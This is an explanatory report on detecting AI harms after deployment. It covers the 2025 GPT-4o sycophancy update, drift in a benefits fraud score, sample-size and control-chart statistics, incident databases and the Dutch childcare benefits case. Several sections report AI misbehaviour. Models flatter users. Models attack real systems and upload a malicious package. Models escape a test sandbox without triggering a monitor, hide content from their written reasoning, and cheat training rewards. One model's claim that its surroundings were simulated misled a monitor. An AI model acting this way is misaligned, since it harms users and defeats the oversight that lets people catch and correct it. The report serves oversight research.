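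An organisation can search stored transcripts for a problem that nobody had in mind when the conversations took place. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August and found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

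Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. The company's model Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years, so a search this large needs another learned system to do the reading. Such a search also finds only what its designers thought to describe, and only after it has happened. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* noted that the organisations involved in that summer's agent incidents took at least several days to detect them, and in some cases weeks or months.

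Users can report problems that no classifier looks for, but most do not. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Some people who are harmed do not know they can report it, or find reporting too much trouble. Often the person harmed is not the user. In the benefits office, the caseworker uses the score and may rate it as helpful because it saves time, but a claimant wrongly refused because of that score cannot report the error through the system.

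Outcome data, such as the results of inspections and appeals, come closest to measuring the harm itself, but they are slow and incomplete. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the correct answers needed to check a live system often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. At the benefits office, inspectors investigate the claims that the score stopped and rarely look at the ones it let through, so the office may learn something about wrongful refusals but almost nothing about missed fraud.

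### Drift

Even if nobody modifies a model, it can become less accurate when the people it scores or the meaning of their data changes. Engineers call this drift, which is a different problem from the version drift of rented models.

Suppose that the benefits office's model has learned to stop claims from people who had more than three employers in a month, and that at launch 40 claims a day fit this pattern, of which 30 are fraudulent. A year later, either delivery companies have moved into the city and many honest people now work for several of them, or the number of such claims has stayed the same but most of the fraudsters have switched to another scheme.

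| Per day (invented numbers) | At launch | More honest people with several jobs | Fraudsters change scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims stopped | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Fraudulent claims among them | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrongful refusals | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| Share of stopped claims that are fraudulent | 75% | 25% | 25% |

An alarm on the number of stopped claims would go off in the middle case, but managers could easily mistake the rise for a wave of fraud and credit the vendor with catching it. In the last case, the alarm would not go off even though wrongful refusals had tripled. The office can tell what has happened only by having inspectors check a random sample of the stopped claims, which means paying for outcome data regularly, even when nothing seems wrong.

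### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's chatbot update shows that a company can have several layers of testing and monitoring and still have no measure of the harm that occurs. A week after the release, the company described what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already updated it several times. Each update included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

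OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong). The new signal probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

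The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was behaving badly. It was endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI reduced much of the effect without retraining by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch.

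About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback. OpenAI took roughly three days to detect the problem and only hours to decide what to do. It could act quickly because it still had the earlier version and needed nobody's permission to restore it. But many people were exposed, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company did not estimate in either account how many of them the update had harmed.

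OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned any of this work into a test that updates had to pass. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users who try to harm others, whereas here the user was the person at risk. The A/B test was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Sycophancy therefore raised the score, and a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

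A rough measure of sycophancy would not have been hard to build. Testers could have given the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's, and compared the praise. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to what its expert testers notice. The last promise is probably more useful than the new tests for catching harms that nobody has measured yet, because the tests cover a harm the company already knows about.

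### How often people notice before the monitors do

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft logged between June 2020 and February 2024 in cloud services built on generative AI, including the one through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. The study compared these with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Customers and engineers raised 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors raised the rest. In the other services, customers and engineers raised only 13.7%.

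The study offers two explanations: nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools made for other software. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents they detected, compared with 74 in the other services. Such monitors seldom detect bad answers, so users often reported them instead.

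Most of these incidents had little to do with the harms that a benefits claimant or a chatbot user might suffer. Among the severe cases examined in detail, 49.8% were slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid outputs, including content filters that let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. The study covers one company and counts only faults that somebody noticed, so the 38.3% is not an estimate of the share of AI harms that automated monitoring misses. That share could be much higher for bad outputs that nobody recognises as bad.

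Relying on people to report problems also makes them slower to fix. Microsoft's engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the alert often named the failing service and linked to instructions for fixing it. A customer's complaint that the answers have become worse gives engineers far less information.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. The organisation running an AI agent can monitor this reasoning, usually by having another model read it. The conventional scores used by banks and benefits offices come with no such record. Deleting a file looks the same whether an agent is tidying up or removing evidence, but its reasoning may show which. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions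 and outputs alone.

In July 2025, researchers from several organisations called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They urged developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that must all hold for the method to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail even if the reasoning is perfectly legible, for example because the monitor is too weak a model.

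By December 2026 there was good evidence that the method was becoming less effective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

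Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends partly on the model needing to write that reasoning down to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take the student about six minutes. When a model solves a problem of that size without written working, a monitor that relies on written reasoning may have no reasoning to check.

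Monitoring also depends on models being poor at controlling what their reasoning contains. In March 2026 OpenAI tested several leading models and found them surprisingly bad at this, which it called good news. A later model had more control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to alter its reasoning in a specified way, the model complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was of moderate length. Under the same conditions GPT-5.5 Thinking had complied in only 1.7% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. AISI also found recent models better at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had explicitly instructed the models to leave the content out, and it gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

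AISI also found problems with monitoring only a model's actions. It told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without reading their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all of them. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend towards more undetected escapes would reverse by itself.

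Methods that make models more capable can also make their reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models get better at reasoning without writing when initial training improves their text prediction, and also after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers describe both abilities as imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but they expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. If they are right, developers would have to give up some capability to keep this method working, or find another method.

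Training mistakes can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable for monitoring. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning during training, because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning. In spring 2026 it found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise it. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to rebuild the system behind them.

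Weaker monitoring also makes a drop in warnings harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but OpenAI had also found it harder to monitor through its reasoning, so the number of warnings alone cannot show whether it misbehaved less or was caught less often.

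### Anthropic's test of its monitors on its own incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

| Monitor | When it acts | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
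| Blocking monitor built after the incidents | Before an action runs | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers against cyberattacks | During the session | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifier for autonomous coding ("auto mode") | Before an action runs | 66% of actions blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
| Offline monitor that reads the reasoning | Afterwards | Missed, about 1% of actions flagged | Caught | Caught, about 50% flagged |

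The offline monitor, itself a language model, missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly said that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor classed the activity as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In the internal research model's incident, however, the monitor caught the harm only because the model's written reasoning identified it, and flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed.

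Reading the reasoning therefore helped detection in one case and hindered it in another. One response is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and alert a person if either run raises a flag. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms. Anthropic has added another offline monitor with instructions aimed at such incidents, and plans to make the existing one more robust.

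The successes in the table also need caution. Anthropic built the blocking monitor in response to these incidents, so the test shows that it can recognise cases it was designed for. The cyberattack classifiers reacted in the opening part of each session, probably because the instructions described an exercise in attacking computers. They also flagged more than 40% of the models' turns when Anthropic tested the actions alone. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much legitimate work. They would have prevented the incidents there by stopping the whole exercise, so the result doesn't show that they can tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

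### What monitoring costs

False alarms are the most visible drawback of monitoring. In the Microsoft study, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in generative AI services were false, compared with 3.8% in other services. One of these monitors sends an alert when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. Engineers could lower that threshold to notice smaller faults, but they would spend more time on false alarms and reach real faults later. A less sensitive monitor, however, can miss real cases. When UK AISI searched for models that cheated in its tests, it adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false positives, so it treats the resulting counts as minimum figures.

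People who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss true ones. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Developers were producing environments faster than staff could check them. A more sensitive monitor may help an organisation very little if its software already raises flags faster than people review them, as it did for NASA's ozone team in 1984.

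Monitoring also intrudes on the people it is meant to protect. Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical details or confessions. Keeping more detailed records makes harm easier to investigate, but it also increases the amount of private information that can be exposed. Removing names only partly helps, because the times and contents of someone's activity may still identify them. Anthropic's tool Clio reports broad patterns across many conversations, which reveals less about individuals. But its developers acknowledge that it cannot establish what a user intended, and chat records alone do not show what people did afterwards.

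Monitoring costs money and can produce evidence against the organisation's own product. Participants in the NIST workshops described weak incentives to report incidents and customers who would not pay extra for monitoring. One asked how anyone could trust companies to check their own compliance when there are so many failures. These pressures can affect a release decision even if nobody hides anything, because the evidence for the release may be clear while the evidence against it is vague, as it was with GPT-4o.

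Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos 5. It trained one version with tasks meant to teach the model to accept failure instead of overstepping a boundary, and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now believes that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

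Workshop participants wanted organisations to record a baseline for each system and to set thresholds that trigger a review or a correction. Setting these before launch helps, because managers then have less to lose by agreeing to them. The benefits office particularly needs such a rule, because it may count every stopped payment as a saving, even wrongful ones. In the drift example, inspectors would clear a quarter of the stopped claims at launch and three quarters a year later. A rule that suspends the score once inspectors clear more than half would take effect in both versions of that year, including the one in which the number of stopped claims stayed the same.

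## How many cases it takes to see a harm

Inspectors need to check only a few dozen stopped claims to apply a rule that suspends the fraud score when they clear more than half of them, because the error affects every second case. A chatbot may do serious harm in one conversation out of ten thousand, so a test of ordinary size will probably include no harmful conversations. People reading the result therefore need to know which rates of harm a clean test can rule out.

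### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers read 1,000 conversations with a new model and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that n conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once n exceeds about 30, the highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is about 3/n, or 0.3% for these 1,000 conversations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read that an operation had no complications.

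If testers find no harm in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, a rate at that limit would mean 1.5 million harmful conversations a week. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 conversations with no harm.

The rule also assumes that the testers would have recognised the harm. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking not only how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, but also how thoroughly they looked. None of GPT-4o's safety tests measured sycophancy, so no number of clean results could have ruled it out.

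### Comparing two versions

Often the question is whether an update made things worse. Let p₁ be the rate of harm under the old version and p₂ the rate under the new one. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that two equally safe versions would look different in 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. If an update doubles the harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 conversations per group.

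| Old rate, per 10,000 | New rate, per 10,000 | Conversations per group | Harms expected in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 16.5 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |

Detecting the harms in the first two rows takes the same number of harmful cases, but collecting that many cases of the rarer harm takes ten times as many conversations. Almost no one except the company that runs the system can detect a small increase in a rare harm.

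People can't read all 470,000 conversations, so a classifier has to label them, and its mistakes further increase the number needed. Suppose it catches every real harm but also wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. The two groups would then have about 11 and 12 flags per 10,000 conversations, and telling them apart would take about 1.8 million conversations in each group. People can bring this number back down by reading the flagged conversations, since each of the original groups would have only a few hundred.

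### Watching the count day by day

A comparison of fixed size gives its answer only at the end. If the team tests for a difference every morning and stops at the first significant result, it will raise far more false alarms than 5%, because each look is another chance to be misled. A cumulative sum chart allows for repeated looking. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, describe the version for small counts, which epidemiologists use to watch for outbreaks. Each day the team updates one number:

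**new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + harmful cases today − k)**

It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance, k, lies between the normal daily count, λ₀, and the count the team wants to detect, λ₁. The standard choice is k = (λ₁ − λ₀) ÷ ln(λ₁/λ₀).

Say a company checks 20,000 conversations a day and normally finds 2 harmful ones. It wants to notice a doubling to 4. The formula gives 2 ÷ 0.69 = 2.9, rounded here to 3, and the company sets h at 6. An update goes out after day 3.

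| Day (invented numbers) | Harmful cases | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3, below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 3, below zero | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 + 6 − 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 + 4 − 3 | 7, alarm |

No single day in this table is alarming. The old version would reach or exceed even day 7's count of 6 about one day in sixty. The chart responds because the high days come close together. The reset to zero keeps a long quiet spell from hiding a later rise.

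The choice of threshold again trades speed against false alarms. These are the averages for the same invented company:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 85 days | About 4 days |
| 6 | About 900 days | About 7 days |

The higher threshold reduces false alarms tenfold but lets the harm continue for three more days. It is probably the better choice for a company monitoring one harm, unless that harm is severe. A company monitoring 100 harms at the higher threshold would still get a false alarm roughly every nine days.

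Cumulative charts are best at detecting small, lasting changes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares a cumulative chart with one that checks each measurement separately. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative chart needs about 10 measurements on average, while the other needs about 44. The simpler chart is slightly faster at detecting a shift of three standard deviations, so factories often use both.

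The chart depends on knowing the normal rate. According to Heidema and colleagues, earlier work recommended estimating it from at least 200 periods, and even that may not be enough when harms are rare. In their simulations, charts that ignored the uncertainty in this estimate had a 40% to 60% chance of giving false alarms more often than intended. Their corrected chart, tested on past chikungunya infections among returning travellers, detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A developer may never get 200 stable days. DeepSeek's releases, for example, came about two months apart, and each could have changed the normal rate.

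### Reports without a denominator

Outsiders usually have reports of harm and no count of the harmless conversations. Drug regulators are in the same position, and one of their tools is the reporting odds ratio. It tests whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Applied to chatbots, with invented numbers, the table would look like this:

| | Reports of encouraging self-harm | All other reports |
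|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 12 | b = 188 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 2,740 |

**Reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (12 ÷ 188) ÷ (60 ÷ 2,740) = 2.9**

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 5.5. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that a ratio deserves attention if the lower end of its interval exceeds 1 and there are at least three reports. The ratio doesn't depend on whether Chatbot X has a million users or a hundred million, since more users would raise a and b together.

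However, the ratio measures what people report, not how dangerous the product is. If a newspaper story about chatbot X prompts 12 more people to report the same harm, the ratio doubles to 5.8 even though the model has not changed. If a scandal at a competitor adds 100 self-harm reports to the second row, the ratio for chatbot X drops to 1.1 and the warning disappears. Cutroneo and colleagues call these effects notoriety bias and masking, and regard the ratio as a first screen before experts read the individual reports. Nobody can calculate from the reports how often the harm occurs, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance explicitly advises drug companies against trying.

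To use the method on AI incidents, analysts would need a shared database covering all kinds of harm from many products. It would have to use standard codes for harms, record the exact model version, and have a way to remove duplicates. The existing public collections come mostly from news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and that its contributors mainly submit articles they happen to read. The "all other reports" column would then reflect journalists' interests. Even with a good database, the method would work best for rare harms that seldom have another cause. It would work less well for self-harm, which, like the heart attacks in the rofecoxib case, often happens without the product.

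### Separating harm from exposure

A rising count of incidents can mean that people report more, that they use AI more, or that each use has become more harmful. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating these explanations. It starts with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the countable risk event, and the timeframe: "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?"

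The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Failing that, the analyst combines partial sources, and failing that, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends place the question in one of four categories:

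| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

Measuring self-driving car crashes per mile reverses the trend in the raw count. US companies must report certain crashes to the national road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Even here, the mileage is an estimate based on an industry association's figures and Waymo's announcements of mileage milestones.

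### Chatbots and self-harm

The study's main case concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The measure is the number of these conversations per calendar year in which the chatbot encouraged the self-harm or failed to discourage it.

Incident databases gave very different counts. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching records for 2024, each about one suicide. For 2025 it found 12 records, with a total harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of those records described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. The last two account for almost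 all of the increase in the harm count. In a similar OECD database, the number of matching records rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers therefore estimated the number of relevant conversations from other sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers assumed the same share for all chatbots and estimated the number of US users from ChatGPT's user figures and its share of web traffic. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

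The estimate of harm is based on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models on difficult conversations about self-harm. It puts the share of undesirable answers at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these shares month by month gives an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Total harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by about 3, so harm per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classed the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in exposure, "mitigating" had a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10%, and no classification 32%.

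This conclusion rests on less evidence than the number of sources suggests. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's test results, so the user numbers mostly cancel out of the rate. The change in the rate therefore depends mostly on how much OpenAI's models improved on OpenAI's own test, and on the assumption that real conversations and competitors' chatbots improved similarly. That assumption matters most for teenagers, who are involved in most of the prominent suicide cases and often use character chatbots, for which the study had no comparable data. The rise in total harm seems better supported, because chatbot use grew so much that the rate would have had to fall by two thirds to offset that growth.

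Comparing whole years also misses short-lived harms. The GPT-4o update lasted about five days, so its effect would not show up in an annual total. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They also declined to classify three other harms for lack of data: AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams.

### Phases borrowed from public health

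In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use monthly data to try to identify which of six phases a harm has reached: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. They use software to correct the incident counts for late reporting, exposure and media attention where the data allow, and then to look for changes in level and trend.

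They tested the approach on self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The phases derived from news-based incidents matched those from the official collision reports in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so media reports carried almost no information about the phase. The researchers conclude that experts should declare the phase, using the software's output as one piece of evidence. To support this, they picked out the main changes in deployment from the incident reports, but this is a weak test because they had already analysed the official data.

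Their second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. The adjusted data show a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools among programmers on GitHub, which is weak evidence of how many people received a fake. Under the six-phase rules, the recent period was "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level.

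The phase model can locate a turning point that the two-period method would miss, and the two-period method is more likely to give no answer. Neither can establish that a particular system caused a harm.

### Keeping some people on the old version

A company can test whether an update causes harm by choosing at random who receives it first. Suppose reports of self-harm rise in the week of a release. The update may be responsible, or a celebrity's suicide may have affected users of both versions. If a random group stays on the old version, news of the suicide reaches both groups alike, so a lasting difference between them points to the update. The company can check again by releasing the update to more random groups on different dates. If the update is causing the harm, reports should rise in each group after that group receives it.

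Like any gradual release, this also limits the damage. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and an update doubles the rate of harm, as before, from 1 to 2 per 10,000. With nearly everyone still on the old version, the formula requires only about 157,000 conversations on the new one to detect the increase. If 1% of users receive the update, that takes less than two days, during which the update causes about 16 extra harms. Releasing it to everyone would cause 1,000 extra harms a day.

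After the full release, a company can keep a small group of users on the old version to detect slower effects. If the group on the new version is much larger, about 78,000 conversations on the old one would be enough for the same comparison. The company should assign people, rather than single conversations, to each version because some harms build up over weeks. It also has to measure the harm itself, which OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did not do. A deployer that rents its model can run such a test only while the provider keeps the old version available.

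The comparison measures only the effect of the change, so two versions that do equal harm will look the same. Measuring the chatbot's whole effect requires a group without access to it. A group without access is easier to arrange for a benefits score than for a product that anyone can open in a browser.

### The figures outsiders would need

Only the company can run these experiments, but outsiders could calculate rates if it published the right totals. For the self-harm question they would need the following for each model version, country and month:

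- the number of users and conversations, by age group;
- the number of conversations in which someone raised suicide or self-harm, and how often the classifier that counts them is wrong;
- the share of harmful answers in a random sample of those conversations, with the definition of harmful;
- the share of users on each version, with dates.

OpenAI's disclosure of October 2025 covers part of the second item, and its evaluations serve as a substitute for the third. Mengesha and colleagues noted that, as of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. A company could publish all of these totals without releasing any conversations, though for small countries or age groups it might have to combine months to protect users' privacy. Outsiders would still depend on the company's judgement of which answers were harmful, unless an independent reviewer could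 check a sample.

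## People affected by decisions: notice, appeal and repair

People affected by a system's decisions have evidence that its operator lacks. If a benefits office stops a claimant's payment for suspected fraud, she knows at once whether she committed it, while the office may need an inspector and several weeks to find out.

A person who knows that a decision about her is wrong can get it corrected only if she knows that the office used a score, can learn what counted against her, and can contest the result before someone who can change it. Somebody also has to count her complaint together with the others, because a single appeal can win back her money but can't show that the score is wrong about her whole district.

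The Netherlands and Australia both wrongly pursued large numbers of people over welfare money. The Dutch tax authority used a learned system to select parents for checks, while the Australian government calculated debts with a fixed rule. Comparing the two cases helps distinguish harm caused by machine learning from harm caused by institutions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It covers up to 96% of a low-income family's costs and pays in advance, so the tax authority settles the final amount later and reclaims any excess. In 2013, during a political campaign against fraud, the authority began scoring applications with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

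The model assigned points for several dozen risk factors and added them up to produce a risk score. Its developers had compared correct past applications with incorrect ones, so an application scored higher the more it resembled those that officials had classed as inaccurate. A self-learning component let the model change with experience. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official, who received no explanation of the score, and the parent's payments stopped at once.

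One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, although anyone who lived in the country legally and worked or studied could claim the benefit. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this. If lacking Dutch citizenship can raise a parent's score, the model treats non-Dutch parents differently from Dutch ones, even if it treats all other nationalities alike.

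Parents learned only that their payments had stopped and that they had to send more evidence. When they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the tax authority often did not answer. One mother, whose case lasted nine years, told the journalist Heikkila that she had at first thought her tax bill was a big mistake.

The pattern began to emerge when people looked at many cases together. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that officials had stopped benefits for 232 families because they used the same childminding agency. Journalists helped bring the affair to the wider public in 2018. The use of a self-learning algorithm became known in 2019, six years after the model was introduced. The data protection authority published its findings on nationality in July 2020. That December a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and in January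 2021 the cabinet resigned.

### What the model did and what officials did

The model selected which parents to check, and the law and officials determined the consequences. The tax authority could reclaim everything a parent had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If a parent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused repayment in instalments. It used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

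The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was true. Its staff discriminated independently of the model, too. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

The rules would have ruined parents over a missing signature even if the model had been perfectly fair. The biased model sent non-Dutch parents into this ruinous procedure more often, and nobody received a reason. Under lenient rules, it would still have discriminated, but the result would mostly have been more paperwork for foreigners. The number of families in the affair does not measure the harm the model did, because many of them, like the 232 with the same childminding agency, came under suspicion in other ways.

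### Compensation in 2026

The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. About 69,000 people applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims. The authorities had assessed all of these victims by February 2026, five years after the cabinet fell, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). About 7,400 parents had objections pending.

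A second notice, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), gives an average payment of just over €40,000 after this assessment. For 43,000 parents, that comes to about €1.7 billion, not counting further damages, cancelled debts, payments to children and the cost of running the scheme.

Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim further damages. By March 2026 about 19,000 had claimed and 3,300 had received damages. About 9,000 others were waiting for a committee that calculates each family's actual loss. Clearing that queue would have taken 15 years, so the government asked these parents to choose between two faster routes that pay standard amounts. In September one of those routes was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle 675 a month to make every offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel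 dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would finish around mid-2029.

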